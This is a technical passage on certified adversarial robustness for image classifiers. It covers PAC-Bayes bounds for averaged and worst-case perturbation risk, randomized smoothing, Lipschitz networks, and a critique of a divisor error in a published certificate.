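Finding the maximum separately for every voter can be slow. A looser version of the bound computes the training loss with one shared worst draw per image and adds a disagreement term to compensate. For each image, this term is the posterior average of the total variation distance between a point mass on the draw that is worst for voter $h$ and any distribution over the $k$ draws that is the same for all voters. The term is smallest when the shared distribution puts all its weight on the draw that is worst for the largest share of the posterior, and it then equals the remaining share. If 70% of the posterior has the same worst draw on an image, the term is 0.3. With ten equally weighted voters and ten different worst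 draws, it is 0.9.

The disagreement term can be far out of proportion to the harm the perturbations do. Suppose every voter classifies all 100 perturbed copies of an image correctly and confidently, with scores that differ only in the fourth decimal place. Each voter still has a worst copy, and if these copies differ from voter to voter, the disagreement term is close to its maximum. Replacing each score by its sign removes the problem, because all 100 copies then tie as the worst for every voter, and the same copy can be chosen for all of them.

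### Decision trees on six two-class tasks

The voters in the paper's experiments are differentiable decision trees, not deep networks. At each node, a tree uses a random half of the pixels to compute the probability of going left. It outputs the expected score of the leaf it reaches. The tasks are three pairs of MNIST digits (1 and 7, 4 and 9, 5 and 6) and three pairs from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The experiments used about 7,000 images to train the trees and the prior, and exactly 5,000 to compute the bound, with $k=100$ and $\delta=0.05$. While minimising the bound, the algorithm changed only each tree's weight in the vote.

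The perturbations did not come from a broad distribution over the ball. For each image, Viallard and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD against the majority vote of the prior, then made 100 copies of the result by adding uniform noise between −0.01 and 0.01 to each pixel. They attacked the prior's vote because the theorem requires a perturbation distribution that does not depend on the sample in the bound. The learned vote depends on that sample, so perturbations aimed at it would break the proof. (The prior did depend slightly on the sample, since the algorithm used it to pick the best of 20 training epochs. A union bound pays for this by adding $\ln 20 \approx 3$ to the numerator.)

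These are the results for 1 against 7, with $\ell_2$ perturbations of radius 1 and sign voters. The algorithm trained a separate vote for each of the two bounds, so the PGD error appears twice.

| Defence in training | Averaged risk | Bound | PGD error | Averaged-max risk | Bound | PGD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 57.7% | 24.5% | 32.5% | 80.1% | 31.5% |
| Uniform noise | 15.1% | 35.5% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 53.1% | 18.3% |
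| PGD | 2.1% | 6.5% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 14.3% | 2.8% |

Training on PGD perturbations lowered the averaged risk from 26.3% to 2.1% and its bound from 57.7% to 6.5%. The same trees trained with ordinary adversarial training, without a bound, had similar errors under attack, so the guarantee seems to have come with little loss of robustness.

The averaged-max bound is higher partly because it uses the square-root form. With 5,000 images, the square root adds at least 3.3 percentage points, which the factor of two doubles to 6.6, even with no training errors and a KL term of zero. The 6.5% bound would exceed 10% in square-root form, so a good part of the difference between 6.5% and 14.3% does not come from taking the worst of 100 draws.

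Without the sign function, the PGD-trained vote has an averaged-max bound of 138.9%. The disagreement term accounts for nearly all of this bound, since the version that gives each voter its own worst draw is 13.6%. Training used a single perturbation per image, which made the disagreement term zero, so the algorithm never minimised it.

On harder tasks, with PGD in both training and attack and the same $\ell_2$ radius, the bound on the averaged risk was 15.7% for 5 against 6, 36.0% for 4 against 9, and 76.8% for coats against shirts. The last bound has no practical use, because random guessing on a two-class task has an error of 50%. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of radius 0.1, a third of the usual MNIST radius, the bound for 1 against 7 was 4.6%.

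### What the experiments leave open about the worst case

The averaged risks in the table are close to the PGD errors, and Viallard and colleagues conclude that their relaxed risks are not too optimistic. Much of this agreement comes from how they made the perturbations, which was to run PGD on the prior's vote and add uniform noise. The noise has a typical length of 0.16, while the attack has a length of up to 1, so the 100 perturbed copies of an image are nearly identical. The prior's vote and the learned vote contain the same trees with different weights, so a perturbation that fools one will often fool the other. The certificate covers an attacker who makes perturbations this way, without using the learned vote, but an attacker who uses it may do better.

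The PGD errors are also only lower estimates of the adversarial risks. For the undefended vote in the table, the PGD error is 24.5%, while the averaged risk is 26.3%. The averaged risk cannot exceed the adversarial risk, so the attack must have missed some perturbations that cause errors. One likely cause is that the attack needs gradients, so it runs on a different vote from the one being tested, with the sign function removed from the trees. The added noise may also contribute to the discrepancy, because it can push a perturbation of length 1 slightly outside the radius.

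On some tasks the bound on the averaged risk is lower than the error a direct attack causes. For classifying 4 against 9, Viallard and colleagues trained one vote on uniform noise and tested it with IFGSM, an iterated gradient attack similar to PGD. Perturbations built against the prior's vote gave an averaged risk of 12.8%, with a bound of 31.6%, but the ordinary IFGSM attack gave an error of 44.2%. For sandals against ankle boots, the bound was 27.3% and the attack's error was 32.6%. These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns only the averaged risk, but they contradict the paper's broader claim that its bounds also guarantee the classical adversarial risk. Results for the votes trained with PGD or IFGSM are consistent with that claim, since their bounds on these two tasks stayed above the measured attack errors.

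### Random noise in 784 dimensions

The gap between the averaged and the worst case is much larger when the noise is truly random. Suppose a linear classifier predicts a label from the sign of the score $w^\top x$. The worst perturbation of length 1 lies along $w$ and shifts the score by $\lVert w\rVert$. A random direction in $d$ dimensions is nearly perpendicular to $w$, so its shift has mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert w\rVert/\sqrt d$. An MNIST image has $784 = 28^2$ pixels, so random noise of length 1 typically shifts the score by about 1/28 as much as the worst perturbation of the same length.

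If every image lies on the correct side of the decision boundary at a distance of 0.2, the adversarial risk with $r = 1$ is 100%. Random noise would have to shift the score by 5.6 standard deviations to cross the boundary, which happens about once in 120 million draws. If we take the worst of 100 draws for each image, the risk is still less than one in a million. We would need more than 80 million draws per image to have an even chance of finding one that crosses the boundary.

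*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the general result for linear classifiers: random noise must be longer than an adversarial perturbation to cause errors, by a factor proportional to $\sqrt d$. For noise that fools the classifier 1% of the time, the factor is at least $\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{2\ln 200}$, or 8.6 in 784 dimensions. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who picks the best perturbation within a random subspace of $s$ dimensions, and finds a factor of about $\sqrt{d/s}$. An attacker who can search only 8 of 784 dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about 10 times as long as the unrestricted one, compared with 28 times for a single random direction. Randomized smoothing uses Gaussian noise to prove worst-case robustness, but for the smoothed classifier, not the original one.

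### Tolerating a small share of bad perturbations

Later work uses a threshold to define a risk between the averaged and the worst case. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) count an example as an error only if the share of perturbations that fool the classifier exceeds a chosen tolerance $\rho$. In the notation above, their risk is $\Pr[a(x,y) > \rho]$. At $\rho = 0$ this is the adversarial risk, except that it ignores sets of perturbations with probability zero. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) calls the opponent in such a setting a lazy adversary, which samples a perturbation instead of searching for the worst one.

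Bounds on the risks of Viallard and colleagues imply bounds on this one. By Markov's inequality, $\Pr[a>\rho] \le V_\omega(Q)/\rho$. For $\rho = 5\%$ and the averaged bound of 6.5%, the result is 130%, which is vacuous. The averaged-max risk works much better here. If $a > \rho$, then $k$ draws include a bad perturbation with probability at least $1-(1-\rho)^k$, so

$$\Pr[a(x,y)>\rho] \le \frac{V_{\omega,k}(Q)}{1-(1-\rho)^k}.$$

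With $k=100$, the averaged-max bound of 14.3% becomes 14.4% at a tolerance of 5%, and 22.6% at 1%. The averaged-max bound is therefore nearly a certificate of probabilistic robustness, but for these trees it covers only the noisy copies of an attack on the prior's vote.

Robey and colleagues argue that rare perturbations cause most of the accuracy loss from adversarial training. For two Gaussian classes with unit variance and a linear classifier, they prove that the best achievable risk exceeds the best clean risk by an amount of order $1/\sqrt d$ for any fixed $\rho$ between 0 and 1/2, while at $\rho=0$ the excess does not shrink with the dimension. With the same geometry as in the linear example, suppose the two classes are equally common, each class centre lies at distance 2 from the boundary, the radius is 1 and $d = 784$. The clean error is 2.3% and the adversarial risk is 15.9%. An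 adversary who must succeed with more than 1% of random perturbations can reduce the distance to the boundary by only 0.083, which gives a risk of 2.8%. They also show that tolerating a small $\rho$ greatly reduces the number of examples needed for learning, but only for classes of predictors they construct, not for deep networks in general.

One training method minimises the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of sampled perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, a network trained this way classified 93.77% of randomly perturbed images correctly, but only 0.71% of images under PGD. A network trained with PGD scored 84.15% and 47.07% on the same two tests. At a tolerance of 1%, the measure the method was designed for, the two networks scored 88.55% and 82.32%. The first network therefore had the lower averaged-perturbation risk, but its adversarial risk was more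 than 99%. A tight certificate for random noise would have ranked it well ahead of the PGD-trained network.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models and reached a different ranking. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reports 99.12% probabilistic robustness after training on uniform noise and 99.63% after PGD training, both at radius 0.03. The paper concludes that adversarial training also improves robustness to random noise. But it counts only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, on the grounds that robustness is not meaningful for images that are already misclassified. Clean accuracy was 94.17% for the noise-trained network and 83.83% for the PGD-trained one. When all images are counted, the averaged-perturbation risk is about 6.7% and 16.5% respectively, which agrees with the order that Robey and colleagues found. Adversarial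 training has a clearer advantage against stronger noise. At radius 0.12, predictions on correctly classified images stayed the same 94.85% of the time for the PGD-trained network, against 70.48% for the noise-trained one.

The benchmark also shows how far PGD can underestimate the worst case. A network trained with the method of Robey and colleagues had 33.45% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 0% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which maximises a different loss. Robey and colleagues describe their method as requiring considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in the benchmark it took 61 seconds per epoch, compared with 30 for PGD training.

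In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) derive a lower bound on the probability that a network classifies a given image correctly under random noise. The bound contains a Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions over inputs rather than weights. It simplifies to Markov's inequality: the error probability under noise is at most the average cross-entropy loss under noise, divided by the smallest loss that a misclassified input can have. This minimum is at least $\ln 2$, because a misclassified input gives the true label a probability of at most one half. Maximising the bound therefore amounts to training on images with random noise, although the method estimates the average loss from reweighted adversarial samples. The inequality applies to a fixed network and a given image, so a guarantee for new images would still need a generalization bound.

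## Bounding the worst-case loss on each training example

An attack such as PGD gives only a lower limit on the adversarial error $\hat R_r(w)$, while a risk certificate needs an upper limit. Pointwise certificates supply one. If we count an error on every example where the network is wrong or has no certificate of radius $r$, then

$$\text{error under PGD} \;\le\; \hat R_r(w) \;\le\; \text{certified error}.$$

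The PGD error lies below the true value by an unknown amount, because an attack can fail through its own design. Early attacks on smoothed networks maximised the average loss over noisy copies of an image and had little effect. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) instead attacked the averaged prediction, which is closer to what a smoothed network uses, and found that this made a crucial difference. Adversarial training also only approximates the worst perturbation, so it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

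### Four sources of upper bounds

Exact verifiers translate the network and the allowed perturbations into constraints and pass them to a solver. Their answer is exact, but the problem is NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Convex relaxations need less computation because they replace the set of values a layer can produce with a larger, simpler set. The proof succeeds if no output in the larger set gives a wrong label. If one does, the input may still be robust. Interval bound propagation, which tracks only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, gives loose bounds, but *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the only relaxation that scaled to large datasets at the time.

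The other two methods change the classifier to make it easier to certify. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how fast the class scores can change with the input, and randomized smoothing averages the network's outputs over Gaussian noise added to the input.

| Method | Scale | Usual norm | Cost per certificate | Source of looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | Small networks | $\ell_\infty$ | A solver run, possibly very long | None |
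| Convex relaxation | Small to medium networks | $\ell_\infty$ | A few forward passes or many, depending on the relaxation | Enlarged output sets |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | 1–2 billion parameters | $\ell_2$ | One forward pass | The score may change more slowly than the bound allows |
| Randomized smoothing | Any architecture | $\ell_2$ | 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes | Assumes the least favourable base network |

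Voráček's *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) called smoothing the strongest certification method available. Salman and colleagues had used it to certify 58% of CIFAR-10 test images as correct at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, or 63% with extra training data. Most early Lipschitz-bounded networks had at most 32 million parameters, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained some with 1 to 2 billion in *LipNeXt* (2026). These networks increased the share of ImageNet images certified at radius 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks.

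Neither method transfers well to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 can have $\ell_2$ length up to $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, so an $\ell_2$ certificate would need more than three times the usual radius to cover it. Smoothing cannot give useful $\ell_\infty$ certificates beyond a radius of order $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For Lipschitz networks built from ordinary layers and elementwise activations, Zhang and colleagues prove that on some simple datasets with $d$ binary inputs the certified $\ell_\infty$ radius cannot exceed $1/(2d)$, although another classifier achieves 1/2 on the same data. Their own architecture avoids this limit by sorting values inside its neurons.

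### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A function is $L$-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance $t$ changes its output by at most $Lt$. Suppose this holds for the vector $F(x)$ of class scores, with $\ell_2$ distances on both sides. The difference between two scores then changes by at most $\sqrt2\,Lt$, so a correct prediction cannot change within the radius

$$\frac{F_y(x) - \max_{c\neq y} F_c(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

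Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid $L$. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In an ordinary network, this product is usually so large that the certified radius is almost zero. Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore keep every layer's constant at 1, typically with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 between its two highest scores at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

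1-Lipschitz networks with orthogonal weight matrices could make the empirical term of a PAC-Bayes bound take much less computation, since each pair of image and weight vector would need only one forward pass, with no noise added to the image. But choosing a posterior is difficult, because adding Gaussian noise to an orthogonal matrix makes it non-orthogonal, and the network is then no longer guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz. Some designs compute each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters, and a posterior over those parameters would contain only 1-Lipschitz networks. Hu and colleagues instead update the matrices directly during training while keeping them orthogonal, so their networks have no unconstrained parameters to add noise to.

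A certificate also depends on the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe a test in which one certifier for Lipschitz networks rated a model robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that radius. A common way to compute the spectral norm approaches it from below, so if the program stops early, $L$ is too small and the radius is too large.

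### The smoothing radius

Let $\eta$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input coordinate, and let

$$p_c(x) = \Pr[h_w(x+\eta) = c]$$

be the probability that the base network answers $c$. The smoothed network $g_w$ outputs the label with the highest probability. Write $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function and $\varphi$ for its density. The key fact is that $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ is $\frac1\sigma$-Lipschitz in $x$, whatever the base network.

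The proof needs only the gradient of $p_c$. Stein's lemma gives it without differentiating the network:

$$\nabla p_c(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\eta}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbf 1[h_w(x+\eta)=c]\right].$$

The slope of $p_c$ in the direction of a unit vector $u$ is therefore $\frac1\sigma\mathbb{E}[Z\,\mathbf 1_A]$, where $Z = u^\top\eta/\sigma$ is a standard normal variable and $A$ is the event that the base network answers $c$. This event has probability $p = p_c(x)$. Among all events with that probability, $\mathbb{E}[Z\,\mathbf 1_A]$ is largest when $A$ consists of the highest values of $Z$, those above $-\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and its value is then $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$. The slope of $p_c$ is thus at most $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$. By the chain rule, the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(p_c)$ is the slope of $p_c$ divided by $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, so it is at most $1/\sigma$ in every direction.

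Now suppose the base network gives the correct label $y$ with probability $p_y(x) > 1/2$. Moving the input by a distance $r$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_y)$ by at most $r/\sigma$. As long as the result is positive, $p_y$ remains above one half and $y$ remains the most frequent answer. The certified radius is therefore

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_y(x)).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a radius of 0.5 requires $p_y = \Phi(1) = 0.841$, and a radius of 1 requires $p_y = \Phi(2) = 0.977$. These probabilities are hard to reach because the noise is much larger than the perturbation it protects against. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a typical length of $0.5\sqrt{3072} = 27.7$, which is 55 times a radius of 0.5.

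Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a slightly more general formula, $\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two most frequent labels. It reduces to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ if we replace $p_B$ with its largest possible value, $1-p_A$. This replacement can shrink the radius considerably when the errors are spread over many labels. If the top label has probability 0.6 and nine others share the rest equally, the general formula gives a radius of 0.49 at $\sigma=0.5$ and the simpler one gives 0.13. No radius larger than the general formula's holds for every base network with the same two probabilities, though a particular network may withstand larger perturbations.

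Smoothing suits PAC-Bayes bounds because the constant $1/\sigma$ is the same for every weight vector in the posterior. Without smoothing, weight noise tends to make networks more sensitive. In a linear classifier, for example, zero-mean noise in the weights raises the average of $\lVert w\rVert$ and therefore the worst-case shift in the score. Mustafa and colleagues give this as a reason for smoothing the networks they certify.

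### A computable loss that is never too small

Their surrogate loss is 0 only if the smoothed network is right with enough margin. In the simpler one-probability form, which their algorithm uses, it is

$$\tilde\ell_r(w;x,y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_y(x)) > r,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(The paper has "at least" in place of "more than", because its adversary must stay strictly inside the radius.)

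This surrogate loss is never smaller than the adversarial loss of the smoothed network. When the surrogate is 1, the inequality holds because the adversarial loss cannot exceed 1. When it is 0, the certified radius around $x$ is larger than $r$, so the smoothed network predicts $y$ under every allowed perturbation and the adversarial loss is also 0. The inequality holds for each weight vector and each example, so it also holds after averaging over both.

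Write $\tilde R(Q)$ for the surrogate loss averaged over the posterior and the $n$ examples. By the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

$$R_r(Q) \le \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\big(\tilde R(Q),\, c\big).$$

Here $R_r(Q)$ is the informed risk of a Gibbs classifier that draws weights $w$ and predicts with the smoothed network $g_w$. The bound does not apply to the unsmoothed networks $h_w$. To approximate the certified behaviour, a user must run many noisy copies of each new input through $h_w$, which gives only an estimate of $g_w$'s prediction.

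The surrogate can be 1 where the adversarial loss is 0. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, an image that the base network labels correctly in 95% of noise draws counts as an error, because its certified radius is only 0.82. Even so, the adversary may be unable to fool the smoothed network on that image.

### Estimating the loss from noise draws

Neither $p_y(x)$ nor the average over the posterior has a usable formula for a deep network, so both need sampling. Mustafa and colleagues draw $m = 300$ weight vectors from the posterior. For each of these and each training example, they carry out the following steps, which they adapt from Cohen and colleagues:

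1. Draw 100 noise vectors and take the most frequent label as a guess at the smoothed network's answer.
2. Draw $N = 10{,}000$ new noise vectors and count how often the base network gives that label.
3. Turn the count into a lower limit $\underline p$ on the label's true probability, which is too high with probability at most $\alpha = 0.001$.
4. Record an error if the guessed label is wrong or if $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p) < r$.

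The second set of draws must be new. A label that was most common in the first 100 draws may have been so partly by luck, and counting those draws again would overstate its probability.

The third step usually uses the Clopper-Pearson limit. If the label appears $s$ times, the limit is the lowest label probability at which the chance of $s$ or more appearances in $N$ draws exceeds $\alpha$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires the label to appear in about 85.3% of the draws instead of 84.1%, and certifying a radius of 1 requires about 98.2% instead of 97.7%.

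The certified radius is largest when all $N$ draws give the same label. Then $\underline p = \alpha^{1/N}$, which is 0.99931 for these settings, and the radius is $0.5\times 3.20 = 1.60$. At any larger radius, the algorithm records an error for every image and every network. Using ten times as many draws raises the maximum only to 1.91. Voráček shows how to shorten the confidence interval by adding a random number to the calculation, which helps most near this maximum.

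On CIFAR-10, where 15,000 examples enter the bound, this takes $15{,}000 \times 300 \times 10{,}100$, or about 45 billion, forward passes. Many of them are probably unnecessary, because the bound uses only a yes or no at a fixed radius. If the correct label appears in about 60% of the draws, a few dozen draws are enough to rule out the 97.7% needed for a radius of 1. Voráček's confidence sequences remain valid however long the sampling continues, so it can stop at that point.

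### From the count to a risk certificate

Let $A$ be the fraction of the $mn$ (weight vector, example) pairs for which the algorithm records an error. Three corrections turn $A$ into an upper bound on the adversarial risk.

The first correction covers lower limits $\underline p$ that came out too high. Each can hide an error with probability at most $\alpha$, so the expected share of hidden errors is at most $\alpha$. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent variables with small variance can stray, then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta''$,

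$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \tilde R(w_j) \le U = A + \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\delta'')}{mn}} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta'')}{3mn},$$

where $\tilde R(w_j)$ is the average surrogate loss of the $j$-th sampled network on the $n$ examples. For $n = 15{,}000$ and $\delta'' = 0.01$, everything after $A$ adds up to 0.105 percentage points, of which $\alpha$ accounts for 0.1.

The other two corrections are the nested inverse-kl steps that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used for clean error, first from the 300 sampled networks to the whole posterior and then from the training examples to new ones:

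$$R_r(Q) \le \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(U,\ \frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{m}\right),\ c\right).$$

With all three failure probabilities at 0.01, the result holds with probability at least 97%.

Only the outer step holds for all posteriors simultaneously, although the paper states that the whole certificate does. The sampling steps hold only for the posterior that the weight vectors were sampled from. Someone who computes certificates for 20 posteriors and reports the lowest should therefore divide $\delta'$ and $\delta''$ by 20.

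### The wrong divisor in the main text

In the main text of the 2024 paper, the inner term is $\ln(2/\delta')/n$, which divides by the number of examples $n$ instead of the number of weight vectors $m$. The appendix restates the theorem with $m$, but two formulas in the supporting proofs still have $n$. The same mismatch appears in the earlier workshop version by Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2023), *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*. The main text of the 2024 paper also omits the separate $+\alpha$, but this changes the result by only a tenth of a percentage point.

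The correct divisor is $m$. At this step the training examples are fixed and only the weights are random, so the data are $m$ independent average losses, one for each sampled network. Adding examples puts more terms in each average but provides no information about networks outside the sample.

As an extreme case, suppose half of the posterior's mass is on a network with no surrogate errors and half is on a network that errs on every example. The posterior average is 50%, but a single sampled network ($m=1$) has an average of either 0% or 100%. Half the time, the sample would be the perfect network, and using $n = 15{,}000$ as the divisor would give an upper limit of 0.04%. The supposed 99% guarantee would therefore fail half the time.

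With the settings of the paper, the inner step has these effects:

| Average error of the sampled networks | Upper limit with $m = 300$ | Upper limit with $n = 15{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.6% | 10.8% |
| 30% | 39.0% | 31.2% |
| 50% | 59.3% | 51.3% |

Most of this difference remains after the outer step. For a KL term of 500 and a recorded error of 30%, the final certificate is 52.1% with the correct divisor and 44.1% with the wrong one.

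Mustafa and colleagues say that their published curves show the bound from the theorem in the main text. If they computed the curves from the formula printed there, the curves are several percentage points too low over much of their range. Readers can check this in the figures, because a correct curve cannot lie below 39% at any radius where the certified training error is 30%. The paper's comment that the bounds barely exceed the certified error on test images seems to fit $n$ better than $m$, but it does not settle which one they used. The correction would weaken the claim that the bounds are tight, but it would not make them vacuous, because an inverse kl never exceeds 1.

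Sampling more networks would reduce the sampling correction, but keeping it below one percentage point at an error of 30% takes about 22,000 weight vectors, which would multiply the computation by more than 70. Drawing 300 new networks for each example, instead of reusing the same 300, would reduce the correction without adding forward passes. The $mn$ losses are then independent, so the divisor becomes $mn$, or 4.5 million, and an error of 30% would rise to only 30.1%. Drawing one new weight vector per example would give 31.2% with a three-hundredth of the forward passes.

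## Training stochastic networks with non-vacuous robust certificates

The certificate holds for any posterior, but it is useful only if most of the posterior's smoothed networks have a low certified error and the KL term is a small fraction of $n$. Mustafa and colleagues search for such a posterior with a training algorithm they call Adversarial PAC-Bayes. It combines the learned priors of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues with the adversarial training that Salman and colleagues designed for smoothed networks. They used it to compute the first non-vacuous bounds on the worst-case risk of deep networks.

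### Learning the prior

The first stage trains an ordinary network and makes its weights the mean of the prior. This stage uses 70% of the 50,000 training images on CIFAR-10, which leaves 15,000 for the bound, and half of the 60,000 on MNIST, which leaves 30,000. The posterior then trains only on the remaining images.

Each stage lasts 100 epochs (passes over its data). In both, the attack radius grows to its final value of 1 over the first ten epochs, so the prior is apparently trained on attacked images too.

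The CIFAR-10 network also uses batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network using running averages taken from the training data. Mustafa and colleagues freeze these averages after the first stage and remove the layer's adjustable parameters. Otherwise, the second stage could change the network through numbers that the KL term does not include.

### Training the posterior

The posterior is a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for every weight, and it starts out equal to the prior. Each training step processes a batch of 256 images:

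1. Draw one weight vector by adding Gaussian noise to the current means, scaled by the current standard deviations.
2. For each image, draw four noise vectors with $\sigma = 0.5$ and run ten steps of PGD to find a perturbation that raises the loss of the network's average output over the four noisy copies.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss on noisy copies of the perturbed image, combine it with the KL term, and adjust the means and variances by gradient descent.

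The gradient can reach the variances because the first step writes the random weights as a differentiable function of the means and standard deviations.

The third step combines the loss and the KL term through the PAC-Bayes-quadratic bound, which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues introduced as a training objective for clean error. It follows from the formula $p - q = \sqrt{2cv}$, where $q$ is the observed error, $p$ the bound and $v$ the effective variance. Every variance $t(1-t)$ for rates between $q$ and $p$ is at most $p$, so $v \le p$ and therefore $p - q \le \sqrt{2cp}$. Solving this for $p$ gives

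$$p \le \left(\sqrt{q + \frac c2} + \sqrt{\frac c2}\right)^2.$$

The square-root bound $q + \sqrt{c/2}$ replaces $v$ with 1/4, whereas the quadratic bound replaces it with $p$, so the quadratic bound is tighter only when its value is below 25%. At $c = 0.0336$ and an observed error of 2%, the quadratic bound gives 10.3%, the square-root bound 15.0% and the inverse kl 7.9%. At an observed error of 30%, the quadratic bound gives 48.0% and the square-root bound 43.0%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that their new objectives helped on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, and suggested that the larger training loss on CIFAR-10 was the reason. Adversarial errors are larger still, but Mustafa and colleagues report that the quadratic objective outperformed the alternatives in their experiments. This is possible because training depends on the gradients of the objective, not on how tight its value is.

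The training objective replaces nearly every quantity in the bound with something easier to compute or differentiate:

| Quantity in the bound | Stand-in during training | Used for the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse kl | Quadratic bound | Inverse kl |
| 0-1 loss | Cross-entropy | 0-1 loss |
| Average over the posterior | One weight vector per step | 300 weight vectors and a sampling correction |
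| Answer of the smoothed network | Average output over 4 noisy copies | Label counts over 10,000 noisy copies |
| Worst perturbation | Ten steps of PGD | Pointwise certificate |
| KL term | One tenth of the KL term | Full KL term |

The factor of one tenth lets the posterior move further from the prior than it would if the bound itself were minimised. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues avoided such a factor, which they call a "KL attenuating trick", because they wanted to study unmodified objectives. The scale of the loss may justify the factor. Mustafa and colleagues list a smallest allowed probability of $10^{-5}$ among their settings, which presumably caps the cross-entropy at $\ln 10^5 \approx 11.5$. If they also divide by this cap to keep the loss between 0 and 1, the weight of the loss relative to the KL term falls by a factor of 11.5, and taking a tenth of the KL term roughly restores the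 balance. García-Pérez and colleagues have since analysed the trick theoretically and derived from it a method for optimising bounds on losses that have no useful gradient, such as the 0-1 loss.

### Why the approximations do no harm

The value of the training objective is not itself a bound, so Mustafa and colleagues compute the bound separately after training. Because the PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior, this bound remains valid even if a poor approximation in the objective leads to a worse posterior and therefore a higher bound.

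The prior, by contrast, must be independent of the images used to compute the bound for the proof to hold. Mustafa and colleagues trained its mean on other images, but chose its variance and its dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random) after comparing the resulting bounds. Strictly, this requires a union bound over all the settings they tried, but the correction is tiny. With a KL term of 500 and $n = 15{,}000$, allowing for 1,000 candidate priors adds about 7 to the numerator of $c$ and less than 0.1 percentage points to a bound at an error of 30%.

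### Networks and computing cost

The MNIST network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, with about 4.8 million parameters. For CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues used a network with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers and about 41 million parameters. They took this architecture from the work on clean certificates.

Training and certifying the CIFAR-10 model took about 30 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, or 240 processor-hours. Nearly all of that time must have gone into the certificate. If both stages use ten PGD steps and four noisy copies, training needs roughly 220 million forward-backward passes through the network, while the certificate needs 45 billion forward passes.

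A single set of noise draws is enough to compute the bound at every radius $r$, because the label counts and the lower limits on the label's probability do not depend on $r$. The radius is used only in the final comparison.

### The certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mustafa and colleagues plot the risk bound, the certified error on the training images used to compute the bound, and the certified error on held-out test images against the radius. The plots in the workshop version cover radii from 0 to about 1.4. Neither version has a table of values or reports the KL terms, so the percentages can only be estimated from the curves. According to Mustafa and colleagues, the bounds are non-vacuous on both datasets and barely exceed the certified test error.

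The printed theorem uses the wrong divisor, so these curves may be too low. A correct curve cannot fall below 2.6% on MNIST or 2.7% on CIFAR-10, even if the posterior has no recorded errors and the KL term is zero.

Salman and colleagues reached a certified error of 42% on CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 0.5. If the networks in a posterior did equally well on the 15,000 images used to compute the bound and the KL term were 500, a correct bound would be roughly 64%. That is below the 90% error of random guessing, but it would still allow the classifier to fail on most images.

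When the bound is close to the certified test error, extending the guarantee from the training images to new ones adds little looseness. The bound may still be far from the adversarial risk, because any looseness in the smoothing certificate affects both the bound and the certified test error.

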